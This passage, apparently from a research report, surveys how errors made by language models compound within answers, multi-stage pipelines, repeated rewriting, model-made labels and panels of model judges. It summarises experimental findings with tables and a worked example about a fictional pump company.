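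One weakness of this view is that variety isn't always valuable. Tarnbeck's costs were $48.0 million, and a web that offered five other figures would be more varied and worse. Several independent readings of the accounts would help, but few studies measure that directly. The decline in variety is also in doubt, since *What and Whose Knowledge?* measured the range of claims in model output and found that it generally increased over time and that retrieval widened it further.

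### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations on these questions:

1. Does a model build on its own earlier mistakes? If it does, e rises after the first error. If it notices and retracts them, repair begins within a single answer.
2. Do later stages of a pipeline recover from an early error, and can they do so without seeing the source again?
3. Do models catch errors in other models' labels and answers? Voting and checking both fail if different models go wrong on the same items.
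4. How much web text is generated, and is it less accurate than human text? The fear of lost variety requires only that there is a lot of it and that it is alike.
5. When search returns generated pages, does accuracy fall, does it hold, or does it hold while the number of independent sources shrinks?
6. Do models trained on generated text get steadily worse, or does human text in the mix stop the decline? Rare knowledge could disappear in either case.
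7. Outside the laboratory, how far have such errors spread before anyone corrected them?
8. Can filtering and verification keep generated errors out of training data without also throwing away unusual but genuine text?
9. Do developers, search companies and publishers have reason to pay for correction? A repair that is technically possible does nothing for c if nobody makes it.
10. Can these cascades become systemic when no system involved has goals of its own? That would take errors that spread across organisations faster than people repair them, or so much reliance on one source that a single error reaches everyone at once.

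## Whether a model builds on its own earlier mistakes

Even within a single answer, a model's earlier output becomes input for what it writes next. Experiments since 2023 have found that an early mistake can lead to more mistakes, but also that a model can identify and retract its mistake. Which happens depends largely on whether the model works through the problem before answering.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

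In 2023 Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions to study snowballing. One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and it always was. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. The third listed 12 flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. To justify a wrong answer, a model would therefore have to make a specific false claim about a factor, a senator or a flight.

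GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 98%, before giving any explanation. A model does only a limited amount of computation for each word, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this is too little to test a large number for factors or search a network of flights, so the first word is not much better than a guess. GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and GPT-3.5 60%, and each wrong answer came with a justification.

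GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677 shows how such a justification arises. People who write that a number is not prime usually go on to give its factors, so once the answer had begun with "No", a factorisation was the most likely continuation. GPT-4 gave 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In the separate session it correctly said that 13 is not a factor, so the false factors seem to come from having to fit the first word rather than from ignorance.

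Across the three sets, GPT-3.5 recognised 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. LLaMA2-70B-chat, which Zhang and colleagues added later, recognised 94%. These figures may overstate what the models knew. One set asked about prime numbers, for which every proposed factor is wrong, so a model that tended to answer "no" to questions about divisibility would have scored well on it without checking anything.

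When the prompt told GPT-4 to think step by step before answering, its error rate fell from 83% to 4%. But 55 of the 58 remaining errors still involved claims that GPT-4 could reject when asked about them separately. Zhang and colleagues saw only a very small number of cases in which it abandoned a mistake it had made.

### Varying the number of earlier errors

These short answers couldn't show whether a model's error rate rises over a long run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. At each turn they named one word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

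All but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time when they had to answer immediately. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, which could have been because the text had grown longer or because it now contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any fall in accuracy after a completely correct history is due to length, and any further fall after a history with mistakes is due to the mistakes.

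Both effects appeared. Larger models coped better with length, and Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they too became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A history full of wrong answers is in effect a set of examples of answering wrongly, and they suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

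Reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. One possible explanation is that rewarding models for correct results weakens their tendency to continue the pattern of earlier turns. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model considers each turn afresh. The models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers, so they presumably recalculated the total from the words and the dictionary. That would be a form of re-grounding, and it would not work if the source were missing.

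Deleting old turns also helped Gemma3 12B without reasoning, but only because the latest total contains everything needed for the next turn. Telling models to recheck earlier totals helped less. Some ran out of room for text, and others made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed agent runs in three tests more realistic than adding up numbers, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. One shopping agent, for example, kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgements are subjective, and an agent may repeat itself for other reasons.

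### How reasoning models recover

In the running-total task, the errors were in earlier turns. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested errors in the reasoning a model is still writing. They took correct reasoning by nine openly available models on 600 competition mathematics problems, cut it off at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and changed the text there, for example by adding a wrong step or a false mathematical fact. The same model then continued from that point eight times, and they counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer.

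The models nearly always passed. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Early changes did more harm than late ones. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even when the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, one after another, and let the models reason between them.

Models usually began to recover by expressing doubt. After a false fact appeared in its reasoning, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. About 15% of sentences in unchanged reasoning expressed doubt. This share jumped after a change to the reasoning and returned to normal within about five sentences.

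 von Recum and colleagues also had another model rewrite the reasoning in more assertive language without changing its content. The share of doubtful sentences then fell to about 7%, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any of the inserted errors. Recovery also takes extra text. A false fact made the reasoning 11% to 66% longer in eight of the models and almost five times as long in the ninth.

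These conditions were favourable because all nine models had already solved every problem, and a different model had written the wrong steps. A model probably finds it harder to detect a mistake that comes from its own misunderstanding, because the misunderstanding is still there when it checks.

### When recovery fails

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used harder problems, which strong open models solved inconsistently. They put a complete wrong solution in the prompt and told each model to check it before writing its own. The table gives the accuracy of reasoning models on 21 problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament.

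| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% |

Reasoning therefore doesn't remove the influence of earlier errors, although the strongest models lost little. Openly available models generally did worse even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong.

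Most of these drafts came from other models, but Cheng and colleagues also repeatedly gave GPT-OSS-20B its own previous answer and asked for a better one. Its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote among its independent attempts rose. This result may differ from the running-total task because the model's context contained a whole earlier solution rather than only short answers from earlier turns. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start over after judging a draft wrong raised its accuracy on one set of problems from 18% to 41%, still below the 52% it reached with no draft. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts.

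A model that expresses doubt about a mistake doesn't always fix it. In long reasoning, *FoE* (2026) traces many errors back to one wrong value or assumption that the model keeps reusing. Correcting that first error stops most of the growth in errors, but correcting one of its consequences usually doesn't. Many apparent corrections change the wording but keep the wrong value. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), training a model to continue from the openings of failed solutions made it better at recovering from early mistakes.

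*PHRBench* (2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.2, but put the false statement in the prompt rather than in the model's own text. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 61.6% with a true statement and 44.7% with a false one, the largest drop among 18 models. It explicitly corrected the false statement in only about 4% of its responses. However, its responses averaged about 45 tokens, so it was answering almost immediately. A model that can reason at length may still be vulnerable when it answers without doing so. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026.

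### Early faults and late faults

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, also found that early errors do more harm, but they studied simulated hardware faults, in which a single bit flips from 0 to 1 or back, as can happen when a high-energy particle strikes a chip. In one experiment, they introduced faults while Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, was answering mathematics and programming questions. The faults occurred as the model generated tokens ranging from the 2nd to the 64th. Answers were less likely to recover from early faults than from late ones.

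Huang and colleagues suggest that early tokens often set the direction of the reasoning and later tokens refine it. Some positions matter more than others. In one mathematics problem, they injected 100 faults at every fourth step. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most of these steps but fell by as much as 10% at two of them. They suspect the critical tokens are ones such as numbers used in a calculation.

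The experiment supports the idea that early tokens matter more, but its recovery rates cannot be applied to false statements that a model produces by itself. Bit flips occur at random, may leave the text unchanged, and do not depend on how difficult the task is for the model. Some of the simulated faults also altered the model's stored parameters, where they could disturb every later step, so an earlier fault of this kind could affect more steps.

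### Is a constant error rate too pessimistic?

For models that answer without reasoning, assuming a constant error rate is usually too optimistic, but self-conditioning is only part of the reason. A model has no earlier mistakes to build on until it makes its first error, so self-conditioning doesn't affect pⁿ, the chance of completing n steps without an error. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 5% afterwards. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is still 37%, but the average number of wrong steps rises from 1 to about 2.5.

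The effect of length, by contrast, does lower the chance of a flawless run. Sinha and colleagues found this effect in smaller models even after a correct history. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a similar sign of it in runs of up to 400 steps. Among steps with no earlier errors, the error rate on one part of the task rose from about 0.1% before step 200 to more than 1% afterwards. This evidence is weak because there were only five late errors on each of the two machines used.

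Strong reasoning models can often repair a mistake before giving the final answer, so it is usually too pessimistic to assume that one mistake ruins the result. In a single response, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers from the dictionary and get the right total at least 80% of the time. That would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step if the model repaired none of its mistakes, but the rate could be higher if it repaired some.

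For weaker reasoning models, the formula can overestimate the effect of an isolated slip on a problem the model can otherwise solve. It can also underestimate the effect of a wrong assumption on a hard problem, because the model may reuse that assumption in every later step.

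## Whether later stages of a pipeline recover from an early error

A later stage of a pipeline may have only the previous stage's output to work from, whereas a model rechecking a step in its own answer still has the question in its input. In experiments with planted errors, some errors disappeared from such pipelines without any checking. But later stages reached the right answer much more often when they could see the source, or when a program with the correct figures corrected their input.

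### What happened to 346 false figures

Singh and Pawar took their 140 questions from FinanceBench, a collection of questions about real company filings. After the Researcher stage extracted the figures, a program changed two or three of them per question, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The table shows the share of these false figures that still appeared in each stage's output.

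| Output of | No checks | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 16.2% |

The first row falls short of 100% because the matching program misread the scale of a few figures.

With no checks, over a third of the false figures disappeared. Most were dropped when the Writer condensed the analysis into 300 to 500 words, so it probably left them out without detecting that they were false. The 26.6% that the pipeline corrected are harder to explain, since no later stage had access to the filings. The Researcher's notes may have given the same figure twice, or included the numbers needed to recalculate it. The Reviewer removed few of the errors that reached it.

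The count may also miss errors that changed form. If a later stage reworded a wrong figure as "a sharp rise in costs", the program would record the error as gone.

### Hidden errors and missing errors

In a separate experiment, Singh and Pawar asked GPT-4o to flag suspicious claims in each stage's output without seeing the filings. It flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the Researcher's notes, 60.4% after the Analyst, 53.2% after the Writer and 50.9% in the final report. A program that compared numbers with reference values did better, but its detection rate also fell, from 91.9% to 67.1%. In the final report, 23.7% of the errors escaped both checks. Singh and Pawar attribute the fall to rewriting.

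Some of that fall must have another cause, because the percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors, including any that had already dropped out of the text. This pipeline ran on GPT-4o mini and the one in the table on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the survival rates don't carry over exactly. But if the two pipelines lost errors at similar rates, GPT-4o flagged about 74% of the errors still in the Researcher's notes and about 84% of those still in the final report. The experiment doesn't show whether an error that went unflagged was hidden by rewriting or was no longer in the text.

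Checking without a source catches only some errors. Singh and Pawar had four more models check the Researcher's notes, where the errors were still plain numbers. The weakest model caught 51.4% of the errors and the strongest caught 87.0%. All four were better at spotting false percentages than false dollar amounts, because a large company's costs can be off by billions and still look reasonable.

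### Checks at handoffs

Singh and Pawar then compared a single check at the end of the pipeline with a check at every handoff. With the single check, 58.4% of the false figures survived, only slightly fewer than the 60.7% that survived with no check. With a check at every handoff, 16.2% survived, and the number of reports free of planted errors rose from 28 to 96 out of 140.

The comparison doesn't support such a strong claim. The end check could detect errors but not correct them, because no stage came after it and nothing sent the report back for revision, whereas the handoff checks passed corrections to the next stage. Errors were therefore almost certain to survive the end check about as often as they survived the unchecked pipeline, and the difference of 2.3 points may well be chance. A fairer test would let the end check return the report to the Writer. In the detection experiment,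 the number-matching program still found two thirds of the errors in the final report, so a check of that kind could have caught many of them. Checking early is still useful, because correcting errors at the end would have meant redoing every growth rate and explanation that relied on them.

The 16.2% is also probably better than a business could expect. The checking program already had the correct values, but a real check would have to find them in the filing and could make mistakes. The program also accepted any number within 2% of the correct one, so it would miss errors that small, but Singh and Pawar didn't plant any.

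They use the results to predict how many errors should survive a checked pipeline. The three checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors, which leaves escape rates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying these gives

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

or 10.6%, compared with the 16.2% they measured. They attribute the gap to rounding and reformatting, which can stop the program from matching a number.

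A more basic problem with the product is that the checks mostly caught the same errors, and multiplying is valid only if each check has a fresh chance to catch what the previous one missed. All three together caught 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first alone. The other 23.1%, about 80 errors, got past every check, which is more than twice the prediction. Only 56 errors remained in the final report, so at least 24 that no check caught must have dropped out.

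The 89.3% escape rate is misleading for a similar reason, since only about a quarter of the errors were still in the text when the third check ran. Of the errors present at each check, the first check caught about 78%, the second 74% and the third 43%. Singh and Pawar take the 89.3% rate to mean that errors are nearly irrecoverable once the Writer has turned them into narrative, but detection worsened much less at that point than the published rates suggest.

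Flagging an error also doesn't always remove it. The first check flagged three quarters of the errors, yet 70.2% of all errors were still in the Analyst's output, so the Analyst must have repeated at least 60% of the flagged figures. Perhaps it sometimes quoted the false figure beside the correction. A model that scored the reports for consistency rated the unchecked ones higher, probably because removing figures had left gaps in the checked ones. That model also had no access to the filings, so it couldn't judge the reports' accuracy.

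### Giving later stages the problem again

Bu and colleagues tested re-grounding directly, using 120 school-style word problems with large numbers and four openly available models with their reasoning modes switched off. The pipeline's four stages in turn extracted the facts, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. By default, each later stage saw only the previous stage's output. The researchers inserted a bogus step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output, then showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, starting with the second stage.

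The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. The last column divides accuracy with the planted error by accuracy without it, so that a general improvement in problem-solving from re-grounding is not counted as recovery.

| Later stages shown the problem | Accuracy with error | Accuracy without error | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8% | 56.7% | 0.368 |
| 1 | 53.3% | 70.0% | 0.762 |
| 2 | 60.0% | 86.7% | 0.692 |
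| 3 | 60.0% | 86.7% | 0.692 |

Re-grounding one stage by showing it the problem produced most of the gain and added about 60 tokens to the roughly 900 already used. Re-grounding a second stage lowered the share retained, but only because it helped the error-free pipeline even more than the faulty one. With all three stages re-grounded, the share retained rose from 0.289 to 0.711 on Qwen3-8B and from 0.230 to 0.707 on Phi-4. It rose from 0.667 to 0.957 on Llama-3.1-8B, but that model's pipeline solved only 20% of the problems to begin with, and the planted error had no measurable effect on it.

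To test whether the longer prompt helped for reasons unrelated to its content, Bu and colleagues replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks. They compared the faulty pipeline with an error-free pipeline that had the full problem. On Qwen3-14B, the faulty pipeline was 22% as accurate with every word blanked, 43% with half the words visible, and 69% with all of them visible. Accuracy also rose with the share of visible words on the other three models, so the benefit comes from the information in the problem.

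However, even with no planted error, this pipeline was less accurate than a single call that answered the problem directly on three of the four models. The single call got 83% right against the pipeline's 57% on Qwen3-14B, 82% against 69% on Qwen3-8B, and 52% against 20% on Llama. There was no reliable difference on Phi-4. On Qwen3-14B and Llama, re-grounding helped the error-free pipeline about as much as the faulty one, so much of its benefit there came from undoing the damage of splitting up the task. A three-stage version did about as well as a single call. In that version, re-grounding clearly helped the faulty pipeline more than the error-free one on all four models, which is better evidence of recovery.

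A re-grounded stage might solve the problem again and ignore what it received. To test this, Bu and colleagues replaced the false message with meaningless text of the same length. This made no detectable difference on Qwen3-8B and raised accuracy by 24 points on Phi-4. It lowered accuracy by 19 points on Qwen3-14B, apparently because the model was still using the correct parts of the message. For the other two models, the earlier stage may not have been worth having.

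When each stage received all the earlier outputs, including the false step, re-grounding it in the original problem still raised accuracy on all four models. A stage that inspects earlier work without seeing the problem may lower accuracy. On error-free pipelines, such a stage lowered it by 19 points on Phi-4 and 13 on Llama.

The pipeline didn't follow the pattern seen within a single answer, where early mistakes tend to do more damage than late ones. Without re-grounding, Qwen3-14B scored 21% when the error entered at the first stage, 20% at the second, 33% at the third and 2% at the fourth. The fourth-stage score is presumably so low because no later stage could repair the answer.

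Re-grounding also works only if a stage can redo the work. On logic puzzles, re-grounding raised the share of accuracy that Phi-4 retained from 30% to 92.5%. On a task of following moves around a grid, the share rose only from 3% to 6%.

### When the prompt contains no facts

Many prompts, unlike the word problems, don't contain all the information needed to answer them. Jamshidi and colleagues had chains of two or three models write about ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Every stage received the prompt and all the earlier drafts, but the facts had to come from what the models had learned in training. Over three stages, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1, but factual accuracy also fell, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

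Of the individual claims tracked from one draft to the next, the later stage corrected 35%, weakened 19%, left 21% wrong, made 7% worse and deleted 11%. In another 4% of cases, it distorted or needlessly removed a correct claim. The hallucination score therefore fell partly because models fixed errors and partly because they weakened or deleted claims.

The choice of models may also explain some of the improvement. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 70B always wrote third, so the final score might be low only because Llama makes fewer unsupported claims. In a separate test of different orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it wrote last, compared with 0.42 when it wrote first. Revision therefore seems to help, but less than the main result suggests. A single model with retrieved documents was 81.5% accurate, which was higher than the three-stage pipeline's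 accuracy.

### How fast repeated rewriting distorts a text

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested longer chains that never returned to the source. They had small models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times, starting each round from the previous round's English. Another model then judged what share of each version's claims the original supported.

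The decline depended heavily on which languages the text passed through. With news articles and Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. When each round passed through four languages and the work was split at random between two models, the original supported only about 5% of the claims in the text after ten rounds.

Part of this drift comes from temperature, a parameter that designers set to control how randomly the model chooses each word. At a temperature near zero, translation through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, presumably because the model had reached wording that it translated the same way every time. At the highest temperature tested, the text kept drifting. Stricter instructions also slowed the loss of accuracy.

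Larger models also damage documents when they edit them repeatedly. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on 52 kinds of document, from recipes to accounting ledgers. They used pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into one file per expense category and then merging the files. Each edit took place in a new session that began with the current files, so the model never saw an earlier version.

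After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 81% of the content on average, Claude Opus 4.6 73% and GPT-5.4 about 72%. The average across all 19 models was about half. Giving four of the models basic tools for handling files and running code lowered their scores by 6 points on average.

These losses accumulated more slowly than the multiplication model predicts. GPT-5.4 preserved 94.3% after the first pair of edits, and ten pairs at that rate would leave about 56%, but the average was 72%. This is probably because the damage was concentrated in some documents. About 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss came from pairs of edits that each lowered the score by at least ten points, while 45% of its runs had no such drop. Few documents were therefore close to the average, and a user who checks one good result learns little about the next.

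The losses slowed but did not stop, and GPT-5.4 was down to 59% after 100 edits. GPT-4o, which is 16 months older, preserved only 15% after 20 edits, so newer models may do much better.

### Which details go first

In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) had three small models rephrase 4.6 million hospital notes. They trained programs to make medical predictions from either the original notes or the rephrased ones. Programs using the rephrased notes predicted deaths in hospital and readmissions within 30 days about as well as those using the originals, but scored 4% to 10% lower on diagnosis codes, which require choosing among about 8,000 specific options. The rephrased notes kept the patient's general condition but lost details that coding depends on.

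A check of individual facts in a small sample agrees with this. The original notes supported about 90% of the claims in Llama 3.1's versions, but those versions contained only 59% of the original facts. For notes longer than 2,000 words, the share of original facts fell to 31%.

References to medical devices and body parts were among the details that disappeared most often, replaced by more general terms. The models' most common mistake was misreading the clinical context. They also confused the timing of events and mixed up measurements, such as mistaking a blood pressure reading for a breathing rate.

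Splitting long notes into pieces of about 150 words raised the share of facts that Llama kept from 31% to 79%. But the share of its claims supported by the original notes fell from 90% to 87%, because the model sometimes filled in missing context that was in another piece. When Liu and colleagues rephrased notes five times in a row, readmission predictions held steady but diagnosis coding gradually got worse, so testing only readmission predictions would have missed the loss.

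Laban and colleagues found that when weaker models failed, they mostly deleted content, whereas the leading models mostly kept it but changed it. Changed content is harder to detect. Someone checking a ledger can notice a missing entry by counting the entries, but has to compare each amount with the original to find one that was altered.

### Keeping a claim in checkable form

In a news story used by Mohamed and colleagues, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, the story was that a bus had been fined $50,000. After 100 rounds, it was that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation. The number appears in every version they published, but its currency and meaning changed. A program that checked only for "50,000" would have passed all of these versions.

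A figure therefore has to keep its label to stay checkable. In the Tarnbeck pipeline, the first stage could pass on the record "material costs, 2025, $54.0 million" with the page number of the annual report, alongside any prose. A later stage could still write about a sharp rise in costs, but a checker would know which figure the phrase depended on and where to look it up. Singh and Pawar suggest such labelled fields and citations as an alternative to free text, but they didn't test them.

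The editing experiments offer some indirect support. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models made almost no lasting changes over 20 edits, and documents with a regular structure were generally better preserved than prose. But models also have far more training on code, so the format may be only part of the reason.

Recording a page number doesn't correct an error by itself. The first Tarnbeck stage would have attached the right page number to the wrong figure, and the error would remain until someone opened the report and read $48.0 million. If another model checks the report instead, it may misread the same line.

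## Whether models catch errors in other models' labels and answers

A label such as "spam" or "safety complaint" usually reaches the next stage of a pipeline without any record of how the classifier chose it. A later model can correct a wrong label only if it reads the original item and doesn't make the same mistake.

### How a good classifier can be mostly wrong

Suppose Tarnbeck Pumps receives 10,000 customer messages a year and 200 of them (2%) report a dangerous leak. A model flags 90% of the leak reports (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the other messages unflagged (its specificity).

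| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak reports | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other messages | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The model labels 95% of all messages correctly, but only 180 of the 670 messages it flags, about 27%, report a leak. Other messages outnumber leak reports by 49 to 1, so the model's small error rate on them produces more false alarms than correct flags. If half of all messages reported leaks, about 95% of the messages the same model flagged would be leak reports.

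If a second model treats the labels as facts, its annual summary will state that 670 customers had dangerous leaks, more than three times the true number, and a third model may recommend a recall on that basis. If the second model also drafts replies and is given only the labels, it will apologise to 490 people for leaks they never had. The 20 customers whose reports the classifier missed will get no safety advice, and no later stage checks for missed reports.

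Anyone who knows the two rates can correct the total, because

share flagged = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

With 6.7% of messages flagged, this gives a true share of 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a correction based on these two rates, which researchers can estimate from a sample labelled by people. The correction fixes only the count, so Tarnbeck would learn that about 200 customers had reported leaks, but not which ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the same rates may not apply to every model whose answers a judge scores, and that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can favour the wrong one.

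### Wrong conclusions from model-made labels

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts and then test whether groups of texts differ. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models, producing 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels. The best models led to wrong conclusions on about 31% of the hypotheses, and small models on about half.

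Most often, the model-made labels hid a real effect. Suppose 4% of messages about one Tarnbeck pump report a leak, compared with 2% for another. The classifier above would flag 8.4% and 6.7% of them, so the first pump's rate would seem only about 25% higher when it is actually double. A classifier can also create false effects if it makes more mistakes on one group's texts than on the other's.

The 31% figure probably overstates how badly a reader would be misled, because Baumann and colleagues counted results just above and just below the threshold for statistical significance as opposite conclusions. The error rate near that threshold approached 70%. But even when analyses using the labels correctly detected an effect, their estimates of its size were often wrong.

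Careful prompting offered little protection, because the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. When Baumann and colleagues used 100 human labels alone, false positives were about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false positives, but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Many researchers may not notice the problem, since 48 of 85 papers that recommended labelling with language models disregarded validation.

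### When labels become training data

A model's labels can also become training data for its successor. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied when this makes an existing skew worse. In their example, two thirds of the female healthcare workers in a set of photographs are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the photographs shows which. A model that always chooses the likelier label will call all of them nurses, so the next training set will contain too many nurse labels. A model that chooses "nurse" at random two thirds of the time will preserve the proportion, although it will label fewer photographs correctly (56% instead of 67%).

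Taori and Hashimoto call a training method calibrated if the skew in a model's labels stays close to the skew in its training data. Let δ be the largest gap between the two. If each round adds m examples with human labels and k with model labels, the model's skew can never differ from that of the original human data by more than

δ × (m + k) ÷ m

Each round, the model's labels move the data away from the original by at most δ, and new human labels move it back. The two effects balance at this limit, which is 5δ when there are four model labels for every human one. Without new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

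In one experiment, half the images showed dogs. After many rounds in which a model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. In another experiment, about 70% of the people in certain activity photographs were female, but the first model predicted "female" about 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that share had reached 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when they supplied half. Most of the distortion therefore appeared before any feedback.

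Repeated labelling can also make an analysis permanently lose relevant information. Researchers with thousands of possible explanatory variables often keep only those most strongly related to the outcome, and later models cannot use the variables that were dropped. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) examines this selection step when each model learns from the previous model's labels. In the paper's simplest case, the original signal shrinks with each generation until the selection is no better than a random draw. If three of 1,000 variables matter and the analyst keeps 100, a random draw retains all three only about 0.1% of the time.

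Zhang and Chen also tested the effect on a dataset with 71 observations and 4,088 measurements of gene activity. Even when they trained the final model on real labels, its errors grew because the earlier selection had worsened. Their labeller was a small statistical model, and their main analysis discarded all earlier data in each generation, so language models may lose information more slowly. Keeping some real labels reduces the damage. Keeping all earlier data can prevent it if the relevant variables still rank highest in the combined data, but a larger sample cannot fix a ranking that has reversed.

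A student model doesn't have to inherit all its teacher's errors, however. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their teachers' 79.2%. They gained more when teacher and student had made different mistakes before the training.

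### Three checkers with one blind spot

Whether models make mistakes independently matters just as much when they check each other. Suppose three models check a report and each misses 10% of its errors. If they miss errors independently, all three miss only 0.1% of them. But if half of each model's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, about 5% of the errors get past every check.

The same applies to Tarnbeck's 670 flagged messages. A second classifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would also flag about 187 of them, and 87% of those would be real leak reports. If half of the first classifier's false alarms contain wording that makes the second classifier flag them too, about 39% of the messages flagged by both would be real.

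Models' measured errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But when most models choose the same wrong answer, a majority vote selects it, whatever the reason they agree.

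Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, which marked other models' answers against their own. The judges overrated weaker models by accepting wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated stronger models by rejecting correct answers to questions the judges had got wrong.

A panel of models can therefore provide much less evidence than its size suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

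n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Even their unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel did no better than its best member.

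Some of these shared errors may be differences of interpretation. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and in half of the cases where all nine models were wrong, the models saw a contradiction that most people did not. Even so, a panel of models that share an unusual reading of the instructions is a poor check.

### Whether stronger models err more alike

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same among 130 models after subtracting the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

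In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked newer models to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Independent judges' worth | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
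| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

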